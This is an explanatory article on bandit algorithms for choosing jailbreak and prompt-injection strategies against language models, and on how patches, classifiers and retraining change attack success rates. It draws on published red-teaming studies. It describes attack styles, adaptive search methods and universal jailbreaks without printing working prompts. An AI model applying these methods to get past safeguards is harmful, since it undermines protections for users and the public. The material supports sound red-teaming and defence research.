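# Bandit algorithms for choosing red-teaming attacks against a model that keeps being patched

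## Why is choosing red-team attacks a bandit problem?

Red-teaming means attacking a system so that its developer can learn of weaknesses before someone exploits them. Red teams for large language models mostly look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to produce output its developer meant it to refuse, such as working malware. Human red-teamers do this well, but they are expensive and scarce, so since about 2022 researchers have been automating much of the work.

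Automated red-teaming software usually runs in a loop in which an attacker model writes a jailbreak attempt and an evaluator scores the target's response (Help Net Security, *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*). This feedback helps the attacker a good deal. In an experiment from *GPT-Red* (2026), the language model GPT-5.5 wrote indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the target reads. It succeeded about as often, on average, as human red-teamers when it couldn't try its attacks on the target, and considerably more often when it could.

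A red team soon collects many attack strategies and has to decide which one to use next. In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) trained ten small add-ons to an attacker model, each for one style of attack, such as role play, slang, misspellings or historical scenarios. In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) had seven strategies for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a contest between teams that attack AI coding assistants and teams that defend them. Attacking teams had a limited number of interactions, so every badly chosen attack left fewer for better ones.

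A budget of 400 interactions is small for comparing seven strategies. In their rehearsals, Horal and colleagues rotated through the strategies for 200 interactions, giving each one 28 or 29 attempts, then let an algorithm choose for another 200. If a strategy really works half the time, its observed success rate after 29 attempts can easily be off by as much as 18 percentage points in either direction (a 95 percent interval). That error is large enough to put a mediocre strategy ahead of the best one, and by then half of the interactions have been used.

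### The bandit model

Statisticians have studied this kind of choice since 1933, when W. R. Thompson considered how to divide patients between two treatments in a clinical trial. The modern name, the multi-armed bandit problem, comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. In the bandit problem, a gambler chooses among several machines with different, unknown payout rates.

For red-teaming, each strategy is an arm and each attempt is one pull. The target is the language model under test, including its filters and other safeguards. The reward is 1 if a judge decides that the attempt produced a jailbreak and 0 if not. The judge may be a classifier, another language model or a person. The planner is the algorithm that picks the next strategy, and the horizon $T$ is the total number of attempts. Ziakas and colleagues and Horal and colleagues both treat strategies as arms, but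 bandits can be applied to red-teaming in other ways. *Efficient Jailbreak Attack Sequences on Large Language Models* (Ramesh, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) used one to learn sequences of queries that gradually shift the context of a conversation.

The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) builds the basic model on three assumptions: the planner sees only the result of the strategy it chose, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each strategy has its own fixed distribution of rewards, from which every attempt is an independent draw. Red-teaming satisfies the first assumption almost perfectly, since a failed role-play attack reveals nothing directly about what a translation attack would have done. A yes-or-no verdict satisfies the second. Patching will break the assumption that the distributions are fixed.

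Even before any patch, the success rate of an attack such as role play is less well defined than the payout rate of a slot machine. The attacker model writes a new prompt each time, often for a different harmful request, so the rate is an average over all the prompts it might write. The planner also learns from the judge's verdicts, which are sometimes wrong. Horal and colleagues chose a judge for malicious code that was right in about 88 percent of the cases it flagged but missed a quarter of the malicious examples. They preferred it to judges that missed fewer but raised more false alarms, because false alarms would have steered the planner towards attacks that did not work.

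### Exploring, exploiting and three rules

Suppose a planner has three strategies and has made 20 attempts. Role play has succeeded in 6 of 12 attempts, translation in 2 of 6, and historical framing in 0 of 2. The planner can exploit this record by using role play again, or explore by trying a strategy that looks worse, in case the record is misleading.

If historical framing works 70 percent of the time, it has a 9 percent chance of failing on its first two tries. A greedy planner, which always picks the strategy with the best observed success rate, would then probably never try it again, and so would never collect the data to correct its estimate. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), Russo, Van Roy and colleagues simulated greedy choice ten thousand times among three options with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. In some runs, it got stuck on an inferior option.

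Three standard rules avoid the trap in different ways. The table gives what each would do on attempt 21.

| Strategy | Successes / attempts | Observed rate | Chance under epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.3) | UCB1 score (c = √2) | Chance under Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 6 / 12 | 0.50 | 80% | 1.21 | 64% |
| Translation | 2 / 6 | 0.33 | 10% | 1.33 | 24% |
| Historical framing | 0 / 2 | 0.00 | 10% | 1.73 | 12% |

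The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, picks a strategy at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the best observed success rate. Horal and colleagues set ε to 0.3, and Ziakas and colleagues set it to 0.1. The weakness of this method is that its random picks ignore past results, so a strategy that has failed 500 times is as likely to be chosen in a random pick as one that has failed twice.

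UCB1 is the best-known of the upper confidence bound rules, which pick the strategy with the highest optimistic estimate of its success rate. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced it. The planner first tries every strategy once. After that it computes a score for each strategy $i$,

$$\text{score}_i = \hat{\mu}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}},$$

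and uses the strategy with the highest score. Here $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of attempts so far, $n_i$ is the number that went to strategy $i$, and $c$ sets how much exploring the planner does. Auer and colleagues used $c = \sqrt{2}$.

In the example $n$ is 20, and $\ln 20$ is about 3.00. For role play the added term is $\sqrt{2 \times 3.00 / 12} = 0.71$, giving a score of 1.21. For translation it is $\sqrt{2 \times 3.00 / 6} = 1.00$, giving a score of 1.33. Historical framing has an observed success rate of zero, but because it has been tried only twice, its added term is $\sqrt{2 \times 3.00 / 2} = 1.73$. That gives it the highest score, so the planner chooses it. Success rates cannot exceed 1, but scores can, since the rule uses only their order. Two more failures would lower historical framing's score to 1.24, below translation's 1.35, and the planner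 would switch to translation.

$c$ matters a lot with numbers this small. At $c = 0.5$, the scores are 0.75 for role play, 0.69 for translation and 0.61 for historical framing, so the planner stays with role play. Horal and colleagues used $c = 2$, which explores more than the original rule.

In Thompson sampling, the planner keeps a probability distribution over each strategy's possible success rates. Before each attempt, it draws one number from each distribution and uses the strategy with the highest draw. In the usual version, which Agrawal and Goyal (2011) set out in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, every strategy starts with the distribution Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $S$ successes and $F$ failures, the distribution is Beta($S+1$, $F+1$), which narrows around the observed rate as results accumulate.

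In the example, role play has Beta(7, 7), translation has Beta(3, 5) and historical framing has Beta(1, 3). The distribution for historical framing is wide, so its draw is the highest about 12 percent of the time. This is also the probability that historical framing is the best of the three, given the record and the flat starting point. The advantage over epsilon-greedy is that a strategy with a long record of failure gets almost no further attempts.

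### Static regret and the fixed-rate assumption

To compare such rules, theorists count the successes that a planner loses through not knowing the best strategy in advance. Static regret is the shortfall against always using the single best strategy:

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t),$$

where $\mu^*$ is the true success rate of the best strategy and $\mu(a_t)$ is the true rate of the strategy used at attempt $t$. Suppose that the true rates in the example are 0.5 for role play, 0.3 for translation and 0.7 for historical framing. Using historical framing 20 times would have brought 14 successes on average. The planner's actual choices were worth 9.2, so its regret is 4.8. If it now stays with role play for another 180 attempts, it loses a further 36.

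Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of attempts, so that the average loss per attempt, $R(T)/T$, shrinks towards zero. Epsilon-greedy with a constant ε does not achieve this. With ε at 0.3 and the rates above, random choices alone lose an average of 0.06 successes per attempt, however much the planner has learned. Auer and colleagues showed that shrinking ε in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the attempt number, makes regret sublinear, but their version requires a lower bound on the gap between the best strategy and the runner-up, which a red team rarely has.

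UCB1 needs no such knowledge. Auer and colleagues proved that its expected regret after $n$ attempts is at most

$$8\sum_{i:\,\mu_i<\mu^*}\frac{\ln n}{\Delta_i} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_{i}\Delta_i,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between strategy $i$ and the best one. The logarithm is what makes this the classic guarantee. Going from 1,000 attempts to 2,000 adds no more to the bound than going from 2,000 to 4,000. Earlier work by Lai and Robbins had shown that, under mild conditions, no planner can do better than logarithmic growth. Agrawal and Goyal later proved a logarithmic bound for Thompson sampling as well, the first for that rule. These are statements about growth, though, and when the gaps are small the constants in front of the logarithm are large.

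The proof for UCB1 shows where patches will cause trouble. Suppose a strategy is worse than the best by a gap $\Delta$. Once the planner has used it $8 \ln n / \Delta^2$ times, its bonus is at most half the gap. After that, it can outscore the best strategy only if chance has made the best strategy's observed rate too low or its own too high, by at least the size of that strategy's bonus. The Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality, which bounds how likely an average is to stray far from its true value, shows that these errors are rare enough to add only a small constant in total to the expected number of bad choices.

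That last step assumes there is a true value that the average stays close to. Auer and colleagues point out that a strategy's results need not be independent, provided that the expected result of the next attempt, given all the earlier ones, is always the same $\mu_i$. So the guarantee holds under a fair amount of correlation between attempts, but not if the success rate changes. Agrawal and Goyal also assume fixed reward distributions, and Auer and colleagues left changing rates to future work.

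A patch is any change to the target meant to stop attacks, such as retraining, a new filter or a new system prompt. If it works, it changes at least one attack's success rate, so the old results no longer describe the current target. Suppose historical framing has succeeded in 70 of 100 attempts when a patch cuts its true success rate to 0.1, while role play stays at 0.5. A planner that picks the attack with the highest average over all past results will try historical framing about 50 more times before its average falls to 0.5, and will get about 20 fewer successes than it would have with role play. The bonus in UCB1 does not solve this problem because it depends on the number of results, not their age.

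Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence (2015), in *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit*, warn in general terms that rules designed for fixed success rates can perform worse and worse as those rates change. When the best strategy changes from week to week, always using a single strategy is also a poor benchmark, so theorists use dynamic regret, which compares the planner with whichever strategy is best at each moment. If successful attacks prompt the patches, theorists can also use policy regret, which accounts for how the target would have reacted to a different course of action.

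### What "keeps finding jailbreaks" can mean

When a red team asks whether its planner keeps finding jailbreaks on a patched target, it may be asking whether regret stays low, whether attempts keep succeeding, or whether the planner keeps finding flaws not yet on record. The answers to these three questions can differ, sometimes completely.

Regret measures how far a planner falls short of always using the best available strategy, so a planner can have low regret and still find few jailbreaks. If a patch cuts two strategies to a success rate of 1 percent and a third to 2 percent, a planner that always uses the third has no regret but finds only about two jailbreaks in 100 attempts. A planner that stays with a strategy that works 60 percent of the time, when another works 90 percent of the time, finds about 60 jailbreaks in 100 attempts but has a regret of 30.

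A reward of 0 or 1 doesn't count distinct flaws, because it is the same for the hundredth success through a known weakness as for the first success through a new one. Zymet, Luo and colleagues observe in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* that attackers which look for effective strategies by trial and error end up with a narrow range of successes, while combining harmful requests and tactics at random gives more variety but works less often. Their own system has to train for both effectiveness and diversity. A strategy that succeeds five times in 100 attempts and exposes a new weakness each time may well be more useful to a developer than one that succeeds 70 times through the same weakness, but the bandit's reward ranks the second strategy higher.

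## Do bandit planners help when the target does not change?

Bandit planners do help, at least compared with picking a strategy uniformly at random for each attempt. They have beaten random choice in several experiments, sometimes by more than 30 percentage points. We know less about whether they beat the best single strategy, because a red team can identify that strategy only by testing all of them, and few researchers report the comparison.

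A fixed target is the easy case for a planner because old results remain valid. If a method barely helped here, it would be of little use once patching began.

### Ten attack styles

Ziakas and colleagues trained the ten style-specific attackers in *Red-Bandit* without using the target. They rewarded an attacker whenever Llama Guard, a safety classifier, marked the attacker's prompt as unsafe. During an attack, a smaller Llama Guard model scored the target's responses, and the planner learned from those scores.

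To separate the effects of this training and the planner, Ziakas and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, once for each harmful instruction in a test set. The planner used epsilon-greedy.

| | Uniform choice of style | Bandit choice of style |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained attackers | 55.8% | 58.7% |

The planner raised the success rate by about 12 points without trained attackers, but by only 3 with them. On a test set of 104 instructions, that is three more successes, which could easily be chance. Perhaps training had brought the weaker styles closer to the stronger ones, leaving less to gain from choosing well among them.

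With only one attempt per instruction, the whole system often did worse than its rivals. On GPT-4o, the epsilon-greedy version succeeded on 36.6 percent of instructions and the UCB version on 29.8 percent, while Atoxia, an attacker that does all its learning in advance, reached 48.2 percent. The UCB1 formula suggests why. A planner that starts with no results and makes 104 attempts can try each of ten styles about ten times. With $c = \sqrt{2}$, each style's bonus is then still about 0.96, which is larger than almost any real difference between success rates. The planner therefore spreads its attempts nearly evenly.

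With ten attempts per instruction, the order reversed: UCB succeeded on 93.3 percent of instructions, epsilon-greedy on 85.6 percent and Atoxia on 82.4 percent. But this measure is a poor test of a planner because it counts an instruction as a success if any of the ten attempts works. The weakest version in the table succeeded 38.5 percent of the time, and if ten such attempts were independent, at least one would succeed on 99 percent of instructions. Real attempts are not independent, since some instructions are harder than others, but uniform choice would still gain a lot from ten attempts, and the ablation only reports results for one.

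These figures also come from a lenient judge. Ziakas and colleagues used keyword matching, which counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals, so an evasive or useless answer can pass. They also ran HarmBench, a public benchmark that uses a trained classifier as judge. The epsilon-greedy version succeeded on 69.0 percent of its harmful behaviours against Llama-2-7B with ten attempts each, and on 83.5 percent with twenty. The system's success therefore does not depend on the lenient judge, although this test has no comparison with uniform choice either.

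Ziakas and colleagues also propose using the planner as a diagnostic tool, since the styles it picks most should be the ones to which the target is most vulnerable. Their data give some reason for caution, because two planners' choices differed widely against the same target. Against GPT-4o, epsilon-greedy used slang for 45.8 percent of its attempts and UCB for 7.3 percent. Against GPT-3.5-turbo, epsilon-greedy used uncommon dialects for 71.3 percent, while UCB used historical scenarios most often. Either several styles work about equally well on these models, or at least one planner settled on a style too early.

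### Seventy strategies and fifteen models

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence, from a test with more strategies and many more attempts. The researchers took 70 known strategies and 15 open-weight models, judged the responses for every combination of model, strategy and harmful request (about 12 million in all), and ran the planners on those verdicts. Each planner first chose one strategy for each of 9,036 requests and learned from the result, which gave it an average of about 129 attempts per strategy. It then stopped learning and used what it had learned to choose strategies for 1,239 new requests.

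On the new requests, Thompson sampling's success rate was about 37 percentage points higher than that of uniform choice, and the rate for a rule called EXP3 was about 27 points higher. The table gives average success rates from a variant of this test, in which the planners explored on five subject areas and then attacked a sixth. These averages were within about 6 points of those in the main test.

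| Rule | Takes the request into account | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised weighted majority | No | 86.2% |
| Thompson sampling | No | 84.6% |
| EXP3 | No | 73.0% |
| LinUCB | Yes | 69.7% |
| SquareCB | Yes | 54.1% |
| LinearCB | Yes | 47.2% |

Randomised weighted majority serves as a reference point. While exploring, it uses the results of all 70 strategies on every request, so it needs 70 times as many attempts as the other planners. Thompson sampling came within 2 points of it.

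EXP3, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire published in 2002, keeps a weight for each strategy. It picks most strategies at random in proportion to their weights, and makes a small share of its picks uniformly at random. After a success, it raises the weight of the strategy it used. The increase is larger if that strategy was unlikely to be picked, because such strategies get fewer chances to succeed.

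EXP3 does not assume that success rates are fixed. Over $T$ attempts with $K$ strategies, its regret against the best single strategy grows no faster than $\sqrt{TK \ln K}$, whatever the sequence of rewards. But this bound compares EXP3 with one strategy used for the whole run, so it does not guarantee that EXP3 will adapt when the best strategy changes. EXP3 also keeps exploring however much it has learned. Under the standard setting for 70 strategies and 9,036 attempts, about 14 percent of its picks are uniformly random, which would lower its success rate by around 5 points here.

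The last three rules in the table are contextual bandits, which choose using features of the situation. Here the features are a short list of numbers representing the text of the request as each strategy would rewrite it. LinUCB, for example, is a version of UCB that models each strategy's chance of success as a linear function of those numbers. All three did worse than Thompson sampling, which does not use the request, even though role play may suit one request and translation another.

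Shukla and colleagues are not sure why, and suspect the way the features interact with the method of prediction. For SquareCB, the settings they list point to a simpler cause. SquareCB gives every strategy except its favourite a probability of

$$\frac{1}{\mu + \lambda \times \text{gap}},$$

where the gap is how much worse it expects that strategy to do. With their settings, $\mu$ is 70 and $\lambda$ comes to about 58. Even if the gap is 1, the largest possible, the other 69 strategies together get more than half of the picks. A planner that random will do badly however good its predictions are, so the result is weak evidence against using context.

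Planners that learn only from their own attempts depend heavily on the exploration phase. When Shukla and colleagues removed it and made all the planners learn on the 1,239 test requests, this group had about 18 attempts per strategy instead of 129, and its success rates dropped markedly. Randomised weighted majority, which still got 70 results from every request, did about as well as before. Horal and colleagues had 400 interactions for their contest rehearsals, which would allow fewer than six attempts for each of 70 strategies.

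Part of the 37-point gain over uniform choice may come from testing the strategies at all, rather than from how the bandit tests them, because uniform choice doesn't use past results. A fairer baseline would divide the exploration phase's 9,036 attempts evenly among the strategies and then always use the most successful one. Shukla and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-70B, but they put the requests in an order chosen to make the baseline pick a bad strategy. It picked one that worked 5.1 percent of the time, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2 percent on the same order. With the requests in random order, 129 results per strategy would usually put each observed rate within about 9 points of the true one, which should be enough to find a strategy close to the best.

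Here too, the planners' lead over uniform choice was largest with a single try. It shrank with extra tries, even though the best average rose to 97 percent when the planners could use five different strategies on each request.

Whether Thompson sampling beats the best single strategy depends on whether "best" means best on average or best for the model being attacked. The strategy with the highest average across the 15 models succeeded 73 percent of the time. Thompson sampling beat that by about 12 percentage points because it could settle on different strategies for different models. On gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it succeeded 49 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the strategy with the best average.

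A planner that ends up using one strategy per model cannot do much better than the best strategy for that model. Thompson sampling had almost no regret on Llama-3.1-8B, which means it roughly matched the best strategy there. The planner's benefit is that it avoids an exhaustive search for that strategy. Trying all 70 strategies on all 9,036 requests would take about 630,000 attempts per model.

### Hundreds of millions of combinations

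With 70 strategies, a planner can collect enough results on each one separately. Zymet and colleagues had far too many options for that. Their attacker model receives an instruction that combines a harmful request with a tactic, drawn from about 50,500 requests and 13,300 tactics. UCB1 starts by trying every option once, which it would never finish with more than 670 million pairs, or over 8 trillion combinations when each instruction has two tactics.

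Their system, Adaptive Instruction Composition, is a contextual bandit built on a small neural network. A language model turns each request and each tactic into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Zymet and colleagues shorten each list to ten numbers. The network takes the 20 numbers for a request and tactic pair and predicts whether the attack will succeed. If a request about fraud succeeds when combined with role play, training on this result raises the prediction for that pair. It also raises the prediction for other fraud requests combined with other kinds of role play, because their numbers are similar. The planner can therefore estimate the success of pairs it has never tried.

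It also needs a measure of how far to trust each estimate. At every attempt, the planner considers 500 random candidates. For each one it takes the network's prediction as the mean and calculates a variance,

$$\sigma^2 = \lambda\, g^{\top} U^{-1} g.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the prediction, meaning how much the prediction would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly. The matrix $U$ starts as $\lambda$ times the identity matrix. After each attempt, it grows by $g g^{\top}$, where $g$ is the chosen candidate's gradient. If the planner has already tried many similar candidates, $U$ is large in the relevant directions, so the variance is smaller than for an unfamiliar candidate. The planner applies Thompson sampling using normal distributions with these means and variances. The lower $\lambda$ is, the faster the variance shrinks and the less the planner explores.

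After a success, the system blocks that exact combination. The planner cannot raise its score by repeating itself, so it has to generalise.

Zymet and colleagues compared an exploratory version ($\lambda = 1$) and an aggressive version ($\lambda$ of 0.1 or 0.01) with WildTeaming, an earlier system that combines requests and tactics at random. Each method made 10,000 attempts against each target.

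| Target | Random combination | Exploratory bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

On Llama-3-70B, the aggressive version succeeded five times as often as random combination, but its 4,500 successes involved only 1,052 different requests. The exploratory version had about a third as many successes but covered 1,321 requests, while random combination covered 864.

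The planner learned more slowly and reached a lower success rate when Zymet and colleagues replaced its embeddings with ones from BERT, an older language model that was not trained specifically to place similar sentences close together. One would expect this if the planner's advantage comes from generalising between similar texts.

On HarmBench, the system succeeded on all 400 behaviours against Mistral-7B and on 93.4 percent against Llama-3-70B. The best competing method on Llama-3-70B, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded on 67.2 percent, a figure Zymet and colleagues took from an earlier paper. Their planner made 10,000 training attempts on each target and then up to 150 attempts per behaviour, so this result reflects the strength of the whole system more than the quality of the planner's choices. The main evidence for the planner is its gain over combining tactics at random, because Zymet and colleagues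 do not compare it with the best single tactic.

### Which results need a fixed target?

All of these planners learned against a target that did not change. Shukla and colleagues went furthest, setting the models to give the same response to the same input every time, so the result of every strategy on every request was fixed before a planner began. They suggest that an attacker could easily update its preferences as the target changes, but they did not test this. In a small trial on Grok, a commercial model from xAI, they found that success rates varied considerably with the model's settings and even with the time of day. Attack success rates on a commercial model may therefore be only approximately constant, even between patches.

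Some of the experiments tested a planner on a different model from the one it learned on. Preferences that EXP3 had learned on the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 worked 87 percent of the time on the 27-billion version, only 2 points less than preferences learned on the larger model. Preferences from Llama-3.1-8B worked just 21 percent of the time on Grok. Zymet and colleagues moved their aggressive planner from Llama-3-70B to Mistral-7B, the easier target, where it reached 55.5 percent, against 56.7 percent for a planner trained on Mistral-7B. In the other direction, the planner reached 25.4 percent, well above random combination but far below the 45.0 percent of a planner trained on Llama-3-70B.

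Old results can evidently stay useful on a different target, especially a related or weaker one. A patch will probably make them less useful than a switch of model would, because developers design patches to block the attacks that have been working.

Shukla and colleagues also removed the 60 strategies with the highest average success rates and ran the planners on the remaining ten. Thompson sampling and EXP3 still succeeded about half the time, compared with about 20 percent for uniform choice. This is encouraging for a red team whose favourite strategies have stopped working, but the planners started learning after the removal, so they had no earlier estimates to revise.

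If the target were patched mid-run, a planner's estimates would still depend heavily on results from before the patch. The network in Adaptive Instruction Composition trains on its whole history and weights old and new results equally. The matrix $U$ only grows, so a patch does not by itself increase the planner's uncertainty about familiar combinations. The rules in *Red-Bandit* also rely on averages over all past results.

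The planner would also have to explore again after a patch. If a patch changed the success rates of all 70 strategies every 1,239 attempts, the planner would have about 18 attempts per strategy between patches, as few as in the test without an exploration phase. If each patch changed only one or two rates, most of the old results would still be valid.

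## What does a patch do to the success rates of different attacks?

Patches usually cut the success rate of the attack that prompted them to almost zero and make similar attacks less successful. They have much less effect on strategies that search for a new attack on every attempt, and some updates make a target easier to attack.

Much of the evidence concerns prompt injections, for which developers have published detailed success rates from before and after patches. Developers use much the same tools to patch prompt injections and jailbreaks.

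### Kinds of patch

Safety retraining changes the model itself. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind generated thousands of successful attacks, paired them with safe responses and trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. This kind of training should weaken a whole family of similar attacks as soon as the new version comes out. If a developer retrains for every release, success rates should fall in steps, which look like a slow decline when plotted over many releases.

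A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. An input classifier trained on examples of one attack should cause a sudden drop in that attack's success rate and change the others little. An output classifier depends less on how the attack works. If it recognises instructions for making a weapon, it can block them whether the request arrived as role play or in translation. The success rates of all strategies should then fall together, but only on that subject.

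Developers can also add instructions to the system prompt or elsewhere in the model's context. This needs no training, but the effect is hard to predict. Shi and colleagues found that describing prompt injections to Gemini 2.0, with examples, before it read the untrusted material barely helped. A warning placed after the material worked far better, reducing the success rate of one of their strongest attack methods from 100 percent on the undefended model to 10.8 percent.

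Account-level measures, such as bans, act on the attacker. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse with OpenAI's banning system switched off. By the end of the tests, UK AISI set off many moderation flags before it found a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests. An ordinary attacker would probably have been banned first. A ban ends the run for all of a planner's strategies, so each flagged failure may shorten the horizon as well as use up an attempt.

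Some weaknesses are in the ordinary software around the model. In the same account, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent with an attack on the model, which worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A fix like this could cut one strategy's success rate from 50 percent to zero without changing the rates of the others.

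### How far do success rates fall?

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a developer can defend a model after seeing very few examples of an attack. They put an input classifier in front of three language models and took one successful jailbreak from each of six strategies. Another language model wrote about 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers trained the classifier on these imitations and on harmless prompts, then tested it on new attacks from the same strategies and on variants, some of which used a different encoding or added misspellings.

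The attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for the same strategies and more than 15-fold for the variants. A 240-fold cut would reduce a success rate of 50 percent to about 0.2 percent, and a 15-fold cut would reduce it to about 3 percent. The classifier refused few more harmless requests than before, because the researchers had set its threshold to keep refusals at their old level.

Peng and colleagues compared this with four other fixes that used the same examples. In one, a language model wrote text-matching rules, which also cut the success rate of the original attacks more than 15-fold but lost much more of their effect on the variants. When the researchers trained the classifier on the six examples alone, attacks of both kinds still succeeded 12 percent of the time on average, compared with about 1.3 percent when they used the full set of imitations.

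The experiment didn't test strategies the developer had never seen, since the classifier had an example of each of the six. The researchers also prepared the test attacks in advance, so nobody could adapt them to the new classifier. They warn that attackers who know how the response works might design attacks to evade it.

Anthropic later got a similar result on a deployed model. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

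Broader classifiers have lowered the success rates of many attacks at once. In February 2025, Anthropic tried 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective known attacks, on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers, and 86 percent succeeded. VentureBeat reported that with classifiers trained to recognise harmful content, the system blocked 95 percent of attempts.

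OpenAI's figures show the effect of retraining over several releases. *GPT-Red* reports that one class of direct prompt injection succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used progressively stronger automated attackers to train each production model from GPT-5.3 onwards.

Ratios can mislead when attacks on a target already rarely succeed. Only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeed on GPT-5.6 Sol, or one in 2,000. Another tenfold cut would be a big improvement for the developer, but a planner would lose less than one success per 2,000 attempts, which is a tiny change in bandit terms. The remaining rate also depends on the attacks used. The Decoder reported that about 3.8 percent of a stronger set of prompt injections still got through.

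### Fixed templates and strategies that search

A fixed template uses the same wording on each attempt and changes only the harmful request. A searching strategy writes an attack and revises it based on the target's response. A patch can affect the two very differently, though red teams may call both "role play".

Shi and colleagues measured both kinds on Gemini. They first ran 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0 on Gemini 2.5, without changing them. The success rate fell from 92 to 18 percent. They then used three search methods to find new attacks on Gemini 2.5. Two produced attacks in ordinary language, and the third assembled strings of tokens. The table gives the success rate of each method's best attack, measured on conversations not used in the search.

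| Search method | Email task, Gemini 2.0 | Email task, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar task, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar task, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, ordinary language | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic, ordinary language | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search, tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

On the calendar task, tree search was almost as successful against Gemini 2.5 as against Gemini 2.0, and it needed half as many queries (2,160) to find its best attack. This may be partly because the retraining data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues also think that Gemini 2.5's greater capability offset some of the benefit of retraining against attacks in ordinary language.

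The pattern extends well beyond Gemini. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one, and all 12 failed, although attack success rates against most of them had been near zero in the original evaluations.

Searching again after a patch does not always work better than reusing old attacks, though. Shi and colleagues ran the three methods against eight defences on Gemini 2.0, and in eight of the 24 combinations, the attacks found on the undefended model did better than a new search. This is probably because some defences make the target's responses a poor guide for the search without removing the weakness. A red team should therefore keep its old attacks and retest them after a patch.

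How large a patch looks to a planner also depends on how much searching counts as one attempt. Suppose a patch cuts the chance that a single query succeeds from 10 percent to 1 percent. If an attempt is one query, the strategy's success rate falls tenfold. If an attempt is a search of up to $k$ independent queries, its success rate is

$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

where $p$ is the chance that one query succeeds. With $k=100$, the patch lowers the rate from almost 100 percent to 63 percent, and with $k=500$ the rate stays above 99 percent. Real queries are not independent, because a good search improves as it goes, but the calculation shows why a red team should fix the number of queries per attempt before comparing success rates across a patch. Otherwise, a planner could make the patch seem to disappear by searching for longer.

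In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one leading system and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, on another released six months later. Once found, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well. The report compares two systems rather than one system before and after a patch, so the 40-fold difference is not the effect of any single fix. But it does show that better safeguards can greatly increase the time needed to find a jailbreak without lowering the success rate of the jailbreak eventually found.

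By May 2026, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. That month, its red team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT after about six hours, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported. An attacker with a smaller budget may find nothing. FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated attack costs for four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

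### Do strategies fall together?

In the Gemini experiment, the success rates of all three search methods fell on both tasks, by 5 to 99 percentage points. Token search lost nearly all of its success rate, while the methods that wrote ordinary language kept at least half of theirs. Tree search was the best method before and after the patch, so a planner already using it would have added no dynamic regret by ignoring the patch.

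A developer can choose how broad a fix to make. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several weaknesses that government testers found in its classifiers. Anthropic patched some of them individually, but after the testers built a sophisticated universal jailbreak, it restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. It also improved its detection of disguised requests to work regardless of encoding. If a planner lists each cipher as a separate strategy, an update like that could lower many success rates at once.

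Some drops in success rate depend on the subject of the request rather than the attack method. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of UK AISI's red team said that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Suppose half of a red team's requests concern biology, and that role play succeeds 60 percent of the time and translation 40 percent, whatever the subject. A perfect biology filter would halve both averages, to 30 and 20 percent. Both strategies would look weaker to the planner, although they would still work as well as before on the other half of the requests. If the next batch contained less biology, both averages would rise without any update to the target.

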